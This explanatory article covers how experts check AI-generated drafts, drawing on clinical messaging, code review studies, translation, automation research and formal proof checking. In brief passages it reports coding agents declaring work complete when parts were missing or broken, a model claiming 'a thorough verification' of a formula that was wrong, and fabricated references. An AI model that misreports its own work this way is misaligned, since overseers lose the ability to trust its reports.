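# Expert Review of AI-Generated Work: How Specialists Select, Check and Approve What Machines Produce

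## What is an expert asked to do when a machine has written the first version?

In expert review of AI-generated work, a qualified person checks, selects and approves texts, programs, images or proofs that an AI system has drafted. This person, the reviewer, decides whether to accept, change or reject the machine output. Physicians now review letters to patients this way, developers review program code, and translators review whole documents. Much of the thinking about this job dates from the 1980s, when engineers and psychologists studied the people who supervised automated factories and aircraft.

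### One reply to one patient

Many hospitals let patients message their clinic through a secure online portal, and some now use software to draft the replies. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes how a large Dutch academic hospital tried this in 14 specialties over 16 weeks of 2024. Each incoming message falls into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork. Each category has its own prompt, or standing instructions for the language model, to which the software adds the patient's message and selected facts from the chart, such as age, allergies, current medicines and upcoming appointments. OpenAI's GPT-4 then writes a reply for the clinician to look at.

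In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman writes that she has felt dizzy when she stands up since her doctor raised her dose of blood pressure tablets, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The machine's draft reply thanks her, explains that dizziness is common after a change of dose, advises her to stand up slowly, and says ibuprofen is fine if she takes it with food.

A careful physician reads the patient's message before the draft. The patient asks two questions, which raise a third she did not ask, whether she might fall. The physician then forms a rough idea of a good reply, which would ask about falls, request some blood pressure readings and probably advise against the ibuprofen, because drugs of that kind can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys. Next, the physician reads the draft and compares it with the patient's record, which includes a poor kidney test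 from the spring that the software did not pass to the model. The draft's sentence about ibuprofen is wrong for this patient, though it would be acceptable for many others. The physician then looks for omissions and finds no question about falls and no advice on when to telephone. Finally, the physician decides whether to repair the draft, discard it or send it as it is.

In real systems, experts must also decide whether to use the draft at all before they check it. Clinicians at a New York health system could start from the draft, begin from scratch or open their usual reply window, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 of them through the system's logs and found that they used the drafts 19.4% of the time. The software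 drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so someone had to decide whether a message needed an answer before assessing the draft. When clinicians do use a draft, they nearly always have to edit it, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary detail add to the editing.

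Forming an expectation is the easiest step to skip, since the draft has already supplied an answer. In *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article on how people work with decision-making machines, David Woods called it a plausible strategy for the user to work out a solution first and then compare it with the machine's. But he noted that the person then repeats the machine's work, when a different kind of contribution might make the pair more reliable. The comparison also adds effort. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions a study in which operators performed worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. But forming an expectation can take much less work than producing a full answer. The physician above listed three items instead of writing a letter.

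### Misses, false alarms and omissions

A miss occurs when the reviewer accepts a faulty output, as the physician would by sending the draft with the ibuprofen sentence still in it, even after improving the greeting. A false alarm occurs when the reviewer rejects or flags a sound output, perhaps because of a half-remembered warning that does not apply to this patient. An omission is a fault in the output itself, the absence of something that should be there, like the question about falls. A reviewer who lets an omission through has made a miss.

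Omissions are worth naming separately because reviewers have to look for them differently. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from spoken consultations, points out that they may be particularly hard to identify, since the clinician must recognise what is absent. A reviewer can check a wrong sentence against the chart, but has little to help them find a missing one except their own expectation of what the note should contain.

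In a made-up example, a machine drafts 100 letters to patients, and 10 are faulty. The reviewer accepts 3 of the faulty drafts, a miss rate of 30%, and rejects 9 of the 90 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. Patients receive 84 letters, of which 3, or 3.6%, are faulty. If 20 of the 100 drafts were faulty and the reviewer's two error rates stayed the same, patients would receive 78 letters, of which 6, or 7.7%, would be faulty. The share of faulty letters that patients receive therefore depends on the machine as well as the reviewer.

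Woods described the reviewer's task using a model from signal detection, the study of how observers tell a real signal from noise. The model has two parameters. Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting a solution, given how serious each kind of mistake would be. A physician who becomes nervous about complaints can approve fewer bad drafts (misses) by rejecting more drafts overall, but will also reject more good ones (false alarms). Reducing both kinds of error at once requires greater sensitivity. In 1985 Woods wrote that very little was known about what makes people good or bad at this, but experiments have since measured it.

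### Verification, curation and arbitration

The physician mostly did verification, which means checking whether an output is correct and does what was asked. Verification requires a standard outside the draft. In this case the standard was the chart and the patient's message. For a program it might be a test suite, and for a translation it might be the source text.

Curation is choosing which of several outputs to keep. *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of the US workers surveyed run the same prompt through more than one AI tool because the first result was not good enough. In one example, a product marketer tries three tools before a four o'clock deadline and takes the third version as "good enough". Comparing versions is quick, but the best of three drafts about ibuprofen may still give the wrong advice, so the expert also has to check the draft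 they keep.

Arbitration means deciding between conflicting judgments, either of two machines or of a machine and a person. It would arise in the example if a separate program for drug interactions flagged the ibuprofen that the draft allows. Hinds and colleagues describe workers who decide between two confident outputs, neither of them fully right. Because both outputs may be partly wrong, the arbiter has to find out why they disagree, not just choose one. Researchers use a similar method when people disagree about machine output. In a study by Tse and colleagues, which *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* summarises, two pediatricians judged GPT-4's draft replies to messages from teenagers and their parents, and a third settled the differences. Some of the judgments were delicate, such as whether a draft kept a teenager's confidences.

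### "Babysitting"

Alongside these tasks, experts do a good deal of watching, correcting and re-prompting, which workers informally call babysitting. The term compares the machine to a small child, who can do a lot unaided as long as somebody stays in the room. Bainbridge was already writing about "machine-minding" operators in 1983.

Hinds and colleagues use the term "botsitting" for the work of giving an AI system context, supervising its output, debugging its mistakes and cleaning up afterwards. They surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on computers, and found that botsitting takes 6.4 hours a week. Only about 2.2 of those hours go to supervising output, while supplying context takes 2.3 and debugging 1.7, so the total covers much more than review. The hours are the workers' own estimates, and the survey's publisher,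 Glean, sells an AI platform for workplaces.

Developers describe a similar strain, though on the whole they still want the tools. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of respondents rated understanding and reviewing code they had not written as very or extremely demanding, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (AI systems that plan and make changes to a program with little step-by-step direction). Yet 83% said agents reduced their workload. Fastly, a cloud company, surveyed 791 professional developers in July 2025 and found that senior developers spend more time than juniors fixing AI-generated code but also report the biggest gains in speed. Both surveys record developers' impressions, and developers may feel faster even when they spend hours on repairs.

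### From operators to monitors

The older literature starts with people watching machines act. Sheridan, in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Researchers first worked on displays and controls, then on models of the whole machine-operator loop, and finally on computers that aid the operator's decisions or carry them out. He calls the resulting job supervisory control. The supervisor of an autopilot or an industrial robot plans the task, teaches it to the machine through instructions, monitors the machine, intervenes if something goes wrong, and learns from the experience to improve the next plan.

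Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, applied this scheme to software development. They watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents on tasks from their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervise the agents. Sheridan's five stages became seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix, and update assets, where the assets are reusable instructions for the next task. Review is now a separate stage, and teaching generally comes after it, which makes sense if developers often learn what their instructions lacked by reading the result. Because the participants had seen Sheridan's diagram before they drew their own, the differences between the two are more informative than the similarities.

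Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described how automation affects the skills of the people who supervise it. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Those tasks tend to be hard, and they come up when something has already gone wrong. Yet operators learn to handle them by doing the ordinary work, which the machine now does. People recall knowledge more easily the more they use it, and they learn the current state of a plant by running it. Bainbridge noted that operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. She suggested that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Whether reviewers are losing skills in the same way is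 a separate question.

Bainbridge's second argument was about monitoring itself. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. Bainbridge also called the monitor's task impossible because, if the computer got the job when human judgment was not good enough, the human has no clear grounds for overruling it.

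Some of Bainbridge's arguments apply to reviewing drafts better than others. The physician checking a drafted reply to a portal message is not waiting for a rare event, because nearly every draft needs some editing. The physician can also stop to think without the situation getting worse, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her point about attention should apply more strongly as drafts improve and faults become rare, or when there are so many drafts that the reviewer has to rush. Her point about expertise already applies. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her argument that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at or what to look for.

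Woods imagined a computer consultant that gathers facts through its user, offers a solution and leaves the user to accept or override it. The user is responsible for the decision and nominally has full authority over it, but in practice can only say yes or no. Woods expected people to settle into one of two habits. Some would always reject the machine's answer, finding grounds to call it unreliable. Others would never override it, because the consequences for them of a wrong override would be too serious. He called this the responsibility/authority double bind, and contrasted it with referral to a human specialist, who generally takes over both the decision and the responsibility. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of workers, describes much the same problem as "accountability-authority asymmetry". In one arrangement it covers, AI systems made consequential decisions that the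 workers then had to explain.

A reviewer who can edit is less constrained. The user Woods described could only accept or reject the machine's answer, whereas the physician can keep four sentences of a draft and delete the fifth. How much this helps depends on whether the physician has time to edit.

### What makes a draft different from an alarm

An alarm contains one claim, that something is wrong, and a risk score contains one claim with a number attached. A drafted reply to a patient contains perhaps a dozen claims, and any of them can be false while the rest are true. The scoping review of portal messaging found that drafts also tend to be longer than the replies clinicians write themselves, which gives the reviewer more to check.

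Generated text is also fluent, so it rarely fails obviously. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a machine that compensates smoothly for a fault hides it until the fault is out of control. Kaur and colleagues, whose study is also in the systematic review, compared ten replies from GPT-3.5, an early model, with ten by physicians. The machine's replies scored significantly higher for empathy and readability but did not differ significantly in relevance or accuracy. With so few replies, this is weak evidence that the two were equally accurate, but it shows that a reply can read better without being measurably more correct. The problem also occurs in code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 41% of developers said they often came across work that an agent had declared complete while parts of it were missing or broken.

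Errors in this work are hard to count mainly because the task is open-ended. Two good physicians would answer the woman with the sore knee in different words, and might disagree about whether to mention her next appointment. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, therefore judged 201 AI replies to real primary care messages by whether they met the goals of medical communication, rather than against a model answer. Any rate of misses in such work depends on someone first deciding which faults matter. The ibuprofen sentence is easy to judge, but one physician may consider a missing word of reassurance an omission while another considers it good brevity.

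## How far has expert work moved from producing to reviewing?

The strongest evidence on the move from producing to reviewing comes from software, because the systems developers use log each step of a review. Developers submit changes to a program as pull requests, proposals that colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before someone merges them into the program. At the company with the best records, machines came to write most of the code, and developers reviewed more changes than before but a smaller share of the total. The evidence from other professions is thinner. A physician who checks a drafted reply carefully and sends it unchanged, for example, leaves much the same record as one who barely glances at it. Most of the people surveyed in these professions spend only a few hours a week on checking.

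### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company sells a customer support platform and pays for its several hundred engineers to have unlimited use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Over that period the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90%.

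It is hard to measure how much of the extra output came from the tools, because developers who adopted AI early were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues. Comparing users with non-users would wrongly credit the tools with that existing gap. He and colleagues instead compared each developer with their own past. They then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months, since a new target or a busy season could raise everyone's output. In a hypothetical example, a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while the comparison group rises by 10%. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives about 1.18, so the method attributes an 18% increase to AI. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it is "staggered" here because developers started using AI in different months. If everyone had started in the same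 month, the effect of the tools would be impossible to separate from the effect of anything else that happened that month.

The basic model is

log(y_it) = α_i + β₁·Adopted_it + β₂·Post_t + ε_it

where y_it is the number of pull requests developer i submits in month t. The term α_i absorbs whatever is stable about that developer, Adopted_it equals one in months when the developer uses AI, Post_t equals one after the June 2025 email, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a coefficient b multiplies output by e to the power b. The estimate for β₁ is 0.354, a rise of about 42%. A stricter version gives every calendar month its own term and brings the estimate down to 0.201, or about 22%. Two further methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, give 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

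The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because it grows with use. In He and colleagues' preferred model, a developer's output rises by about 12% when they start using AI and reaches 1.46 times its earlier level at April 2026 usage. The growth after the initial jump is correlated with heavier use but may not be caused by it, since productive developers may simply use the tools more.

The company came close to its goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces. Managers had the largest proportional gain from adopting AI, about 86%, although that estimate is based on only 42 people. He et al. suggest that managers who had shipped little code were contributing more of it, so AI returned this group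 to producing.

### Twice the load for each reviewer

The staggered comparison applies to output. For review, He and colleagues simply describe how the company changed over time, with no comparison group, so other changes at the company may have contributed. These are their main figures:

| Measure | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | baseline | 3.1 times as many |
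| Developers acting as reviewers | baseline | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | baseline | 2.0 times as many |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with human approval and no comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell while total volume tripled. If the figures share a baseline, for every 100 pull requests at the start, 89 had a human review and 39 had a written comment. By the end there were 310, of which about 211 had a human review and 65 had a written comment. People were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests and commenting on about two-thirds more, but the number that no human reviewed also rose, from 11 to about 99.

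The extra effort went mostly into approvals. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The records don't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, or was rubber-stamped without any substantive examination.

When people did review machine-written changes, they do not seem to have neglected them. In a comparison by He and colleagues, AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, but went through no more rounds of revision. Merging slowed for changes that received a written comment. Before volume rose sharply, the slowest tenth of these changes took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That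 threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company coped by letting more changes skip this kind of review, and late in the period it began to let some through on AI review and automatic approval.

Developers also do a good deal of checking before they open a pull request. A developer who asks an AI agent for a change is the first to review it, and may read the code, run it and send it back several times before submitting anything. The company's review figures leave out this work, so they may understate how far its experts have moved towards reviewing. The developer who requested a change may also be the only person who examines it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that this was true of 40.1% of agent-written pull requests in a sample of public projects. No one but the author had examined 21.5% of the human-written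 ones.

### Did thinner review let more faults through?

If the changes that skipped human review had been full of serious faults, developers should soon have been undoing and repairing them, but He and colleagues found very little sign of this. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests.

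The researchers also found that in the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (the store that holds a program's code and its history) than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which defects should not cause. People who submit AI-written changes seem to be busier in general, and the 0.5-point difference between the two figures is well within chance.

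This is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Many of the human approvals the company gave up may have caught few problems, which would slightly weaken the case for human review. The automated reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch, but the study does not measure how good the automated reviewers were.

He and colleagues give several reasons why their measures could miss harm. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they call essentially flat, and it is a weak measure of quality once human or automated reviewers have become more lenient. The company may apply its AI label more readily to safe changes. The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall simply because the number of other pull requests rises. Neither measure counts production incidents, undetected defects, or code that works today but will be hard to change in three years.

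At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer in the study had risen 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without access to the company's bug tracker, He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were clearing old defects or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. AI tools also write more uniform titles, which may make fixes easier to count. The company's generous budgets and many new repositories also made it an unusually favourable site. In repositories that dated from before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only about 12% and not statistically significant.

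### Public projects point in more than one direction

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for projects on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Each project had at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Of the pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from other AI agents, and 16% showed some human participation.

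Much of this apparent drop in human oversight reflects the kind of project. In repositories where Duma and colleagues had both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans', counting unreviewed ones in the total. In the remaining repositories, by subtraction, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of the agents' pull requests. Duma and colleagues also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody approved it. At the company He and colleagues studied, that rule would have missed the human review of about half of all pull requests.

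On agent-written changes, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. Reviewers of agent-written changes are therefore partly directing the next draft, so a count of review comments includes these instructions as well as evaluation.

The trend over time is disputed. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the same level as for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026. But *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews, found that approval rates for agents' changes rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while their effort on line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Agarwal and colleagues treat the two results as opposed, but they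 could both be right, since the first concerns whether anybody reviews a change and the second concerns how closely a given person reviews after many changes.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such findings are fragile. In their data, agent-written changes receive more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author.

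The largest of these studies of public projects has a similar problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared pull requests from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. The pull requests came from 2,135 repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. In the later period, people reviewed about 80% of merged changes with no trace of AI, about the same as in 2024. For changes with a trace of AI, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

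The size of that gap depends on the averaging method. The pooled rate counts each pull request once, so a few projects that merge thousands of machine-written changes with little review can lower it. Bodkin and colleagues also averaged the projects' rates, weighting each project by its number of core contributors. For June 2026, the pooled rates are 71.2% for changes with a trace of AI and 78.8% for the rest, while the weighted rates are 78.1% and 78.2%. The pooled rates describe the average change, while the weighted rates are closer to describing the average contributor's project. The pooled rates are probably more useful to someone worried about unreviewed code, but they don't establish that reviewers in general skip machine-written changes.

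A third group consists of what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the share fell much less, to around 40%. The label is based only on volume, and nobody checked whether AI wrote the changes.

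Human comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, to 46% of the 2024 level for changes without a trace of AI and 36% for those with one. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of reduced attention. However, calculations from their monthly figures show that the average number of human comments per reviewed pull request fell by only about a quarter, from about 1.45 in early 2024 to about 1.1 in June 2026, with or without a trace of AI. The rest of the decline comes from longer changes, which grew from roughly 370 lines to 600 without a trace of AI and 770 with one. Reviewers seem to comment on each change almost as much as they used to, though changes are now much longer.

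### Testing whether anyone understands the code

Bodkin and colleagues focus mainly on the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, where the shift has gone furthest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, which it defines as doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could do all of this without understanding what they approve.

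The proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, which resembles an oral exam. Independent auditors with inside access pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a new component, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice and ask those people to explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it fails. The team may use AI tools to navigate the code but not to answer the questions. Nobody has to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field knows, and only one person on the team needs to be able to answer each question. If the team fails the audit, the release of any system that depends on the work is paused until the team can show that it understands the work.

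One invented case in the paper concerns a program that runs experiments and automatically promotes the best result. Every pull request has a review, and all the usual indicators look good. The team leader describes the design fluently, then says that experiments that stop early don't count in the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that they do count, because the program fills in their missing scores with the median of the others. Nobody knows whether the program has already promoted a faulty result. The auditors fail the team, although it would have scored 100% on review coverage.

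Auditors could check a random sample of the work. If a share p of all work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits, so sampling is much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than an isolated one. The method also depends on auditors being able to tell real understanding from last-minute study, and the authors say they still need to try it at a working laboratory.

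### Open-source maintainers

In a company, the same employer pays the author and the reviewer, but open-source maintainers, who run a public project and decide what goes into it, often review submissions from strangers. Agarwal and colleagues describe a widespread concern that low-quality machine-written contributions are flooding these projects and shifting the burden of review onto maintainers. An author can now produce a plausible change in minutes without knowing the project, and the maintainer then has to find out whether it is any good.

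Bodkin and colleagues' counts for AI projects are consistent with this complaint but don't prove it. Submissions rose from 72,290 in the first quarter of 2024 to 285,088 in the second quarter of 2026. The share merged within eight weeks fell from 75% to 57%, so the number left unmerged rose from about 18,000 to about 124,000. Most of the growth came from new people, as the number of human accounts submitting changes rose from about 9,600 to 37,900. The number of active authors who were owners, members or collaborators of the projects grew more slowly, from about 1,400 to 3,500.

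Some of this reflects the projects' success. The researchers chose prominent projects, which attract newcomers, and the number of active repositories in the data more than doubled. A pull request may also remain unmerged because its author gave up or someone else fixed the problem first. Still, maintainers had to deal with many more submissions that were never merged, and a count of merged pull requests leaves that work out.

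### Translators, editors and report writers

Translation agencies were using machine drafts long before today's chatbots, and for many translators reviewing has become the main job. In post-editing, software translates the text first and a translator corrects it. Akhil Bhardwaj, a management researcher at the University of Bath, writes in the Jamaica Gleaner's *AI is creating jobs as well as erasing them* (2026) that this is now the main workflow in many agencies. Freelancers earn less for it than for translating from scratch. He adds that, according to research, post-editing takes similar or greater mental effort, and many translators find it tedious and deskilling. Bhardwaj is summarising other people's work and gives no figures. If he is right about effort, though, translators are paid as if they were making light corrections when they still have to understand the whole source text.

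Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly because they feared the same arrangement, in which studios would generate first drafts with AI and then hire writers to polish them cheaply. Under their agreement, studios cannot credit AI as a writer or force writers to use it. Bhardwaj notes that freelance translators have no comparable union. This may explain why their agencies could change the job with less resistance.

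In newsrooms the review task is smaller and easier to see. In September 2023 the Norwegian newspaper VG published an AI-written summary that said the footballer Erling Haaland had been shot. A photographer had taken pictures of him as a Viking, and the AI had misunderstood one word. According to an essay in Social Europe, whose author works with several newspapers, an editor at those papers now reads every summary before publication. Few of these journalists spent their days writing summaries before, so reviewing summaries is an extra task on top of their reporting.

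The same essay counts IKEA's call centres as part of the trend. The company's customer service bot eventually handled nearly three-quarters of the customers who used it, and IKEA retrained 8,500 employees to take harder cases and sell interior design by video. The essay calls these people "the check", which is a loose use of the term, because an employee who takes over a call that the bot could not resolve is doing the task themselves. Their role is closer to that of Bainbridge's operators, who were left with whatever the machine could not do.

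Office reports raise a different problem, because the author and the reviewer may be different people with different expertise. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, draws on an industry panel the two researchers held in New Zealand. It describes employees who are good at prompting and can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on subjects they know little about. A specialist then does a "sanity check", which takes hours of reading and rewriting. Reviewers used to do about 20% of the work on a document and authors the rest. Tate and Yang say that reviewers now do more than 80%.

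The two percentages are shares of a total that has changed. Suppose a report once took 40 hours to write and 10 to review. If it now takes half an hour to generate and four hours to review, the reviewer's share has risen from 20% to 89%, although the reviewer spends six hours less on it. But faster drafting can lead to more reports, and reviewing three in a week would take 12 hours. Tate and Yang's panel suggests that this is happening. They write that some reviewers simply "let it go" when they cannot keep up. The two percentages are informed impressions from a discussion, and nobody timed the work.

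### How many hours go into checking?

Surveys cover far more occupations than the software studies, but they rely on people's estimates of their own time. In a survey by Hinds and colleagues for Glean, respondents estimated that they spend about 2.2 hours a week supervising AI output. That is a little over 5% of a 40-hour week, even though the respondents do most of their work on computers.

In October 2026, the business publication Founder Reports surveyed 2,052 US employees who used AI for work at least once a week. It asked about botsitting as a whole, which includes training, overseeing, checking and fixing AI's work. Founder Reports wrote in an article carried by Boston 25 News that 31.6% said they spend three hours a week or more on these tasks, and 8.4% said more than ten. Among managers and above, 40.7% spend at least three hours, compared with 25% of employees who do not manage anyone.

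In an earlier survey by the same publisher, from May 2026, 57% of managers and above said they had fixed work from a colleague who had relied too heavily on AI, compared with 38% of other employees. Managers review other people's work anyway, so some of this difference would exist without AI. The survey also counts someone who has rewritten one memo the same as someone who does so daily. Some workers call this material "workslop", output that looks professional but leaves the recipient to find out whether it is any good. A retail director whom Bhardwaj quotes from a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* report had to check such information against their own research and then set up meetings with other supervisors to resolve the problem. An estimate of hours spent checking could easily leave out those meetings.

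Workers' estimates of the time they save differ widely between surveys. Workers in Glean's survey reported saving roughly 11 hours a week through automation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) gives much smaller figures from a March 2026 survey. Among people who had used AI at work in the previous week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, so neither refutes the other. But Glean has a commercial interest in finding that workers save a lot of time and lose part of it to poor tools, because it sells tools meant to be better.

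Denmark has better data on what happens to whole jobs. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, and linked their answers to employment records. Chatbots had created new tasks for workers but had minimal economic effects. The Founder Reports article attributes to the same researchers a finding that 59% of these new tasks, not of all tasks, were implementation and oversight. Most jobs in Denmark in those years seem to have gained some checking work without becoming mainly about checking.

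## When does checking cost less than doing the work oneself?

Employers give experts machine drafts to check because they assume that checking work takes less effort than producing it. For some tasks it takes far less, but for others the reviewer has to repeat most of the work to find out whether the draft is right, and the harm from one missed error can outweigh the effort the draft saved.

Factorisation is the standard example of work that is easy to check. Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 by trying each prime number in turn succeeds on the 24th attempt, with 89. Someone who already has 89 and 97 can check them with a single multiplication. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find the factors. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues,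 2025) uses factorisation to illustrate "verification asymmetry", the idea that verifying a solution is often easier than generating one.

### From a factorisation to a strategy paper

The size of the asymmetry depends on what the reviewer can check the draft against.

| Task | What is cheap to check | What still takes expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | The product of the factors | Almost nothing |
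| Proof in a formal language | Every logical step, by running a proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Program with tests | The tested behaviour, by running the tests | Everything the tests leave out |
| Legal memo | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether they support the argument, and which cases are missing |
| Strategy paper | The arithmetic and the quoted facts | Whether the plan is any good |

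A program that calculates delivery charges can pass twenty tests and still overcharge for an order that none of them covers. If the same AI agent wrote the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. A reviewer of a legal memo can look up a citation in a minute, but has to read the case to know whether it supports the point, and has to repeat some of the research to notice a missing precedent. A strategy paper has no correct answer to compare it with, and even its results a few years later may not show whether the advice was good.

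A single project can contain several of these tasks. Bui-Thanh (2026), in *The AI Research Assistant*, describes using two AI systems to work on error formulas for a method of numerical integration. His students had solved two cases by hand in about ten weeks. One of the systems quickly reproduced their solutions and solved two more cases, and he verified all of the results. A proposed solution to a set of equations is generally easy to check by substituting it back in. But when he asked for a longer formula, one system gave a result with factorials missing, along with a statement that it had completed "a thorough verification". The other gave the correct formula.

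Checking references was harder. In a separate project, Bui-Thanh found that some of the references an AI system suggested did not exist, and that others did not support the claims attached to them. He concludes that AI sped up the research but that every step needed human verification. He did not time the checking, so his account doesn't show how much of the time saved went to it.

### What a formal check settles

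Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which presents an AI model's attempts at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. Writing a proof in a formal language reduces that work. In Lean, the most prominent formal language in recent AI mathematics, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks each step against basic axioms and rejects any that does not follow. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the same bug is unlikely to occur in two of them.

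Formalising proofs in Lean can greatly reduce how much a human reviewer has to read. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with proofs formalised in Lean. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a file in the release lists the twelve main formal statements, so a reviewer checking the translation into Lean can read those instead of 249 pages.

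Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it. A person still has to read that statement and the definitions it relies on, and decide whether it expresses the intended problem. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a familiar-looking formula can mean something a mathematician would not expect. A theorem can also include a condition that nothing satisfies, which makes it true but uninformative.

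Reviewers recently did this kind of check on two famous problems. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of formal mathematics, then expressed confidence in the proof. They checked whether the code compiled and whether it stated the right hypothesis, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. No conventional written explanation of the argument exists yet. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge conceded he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

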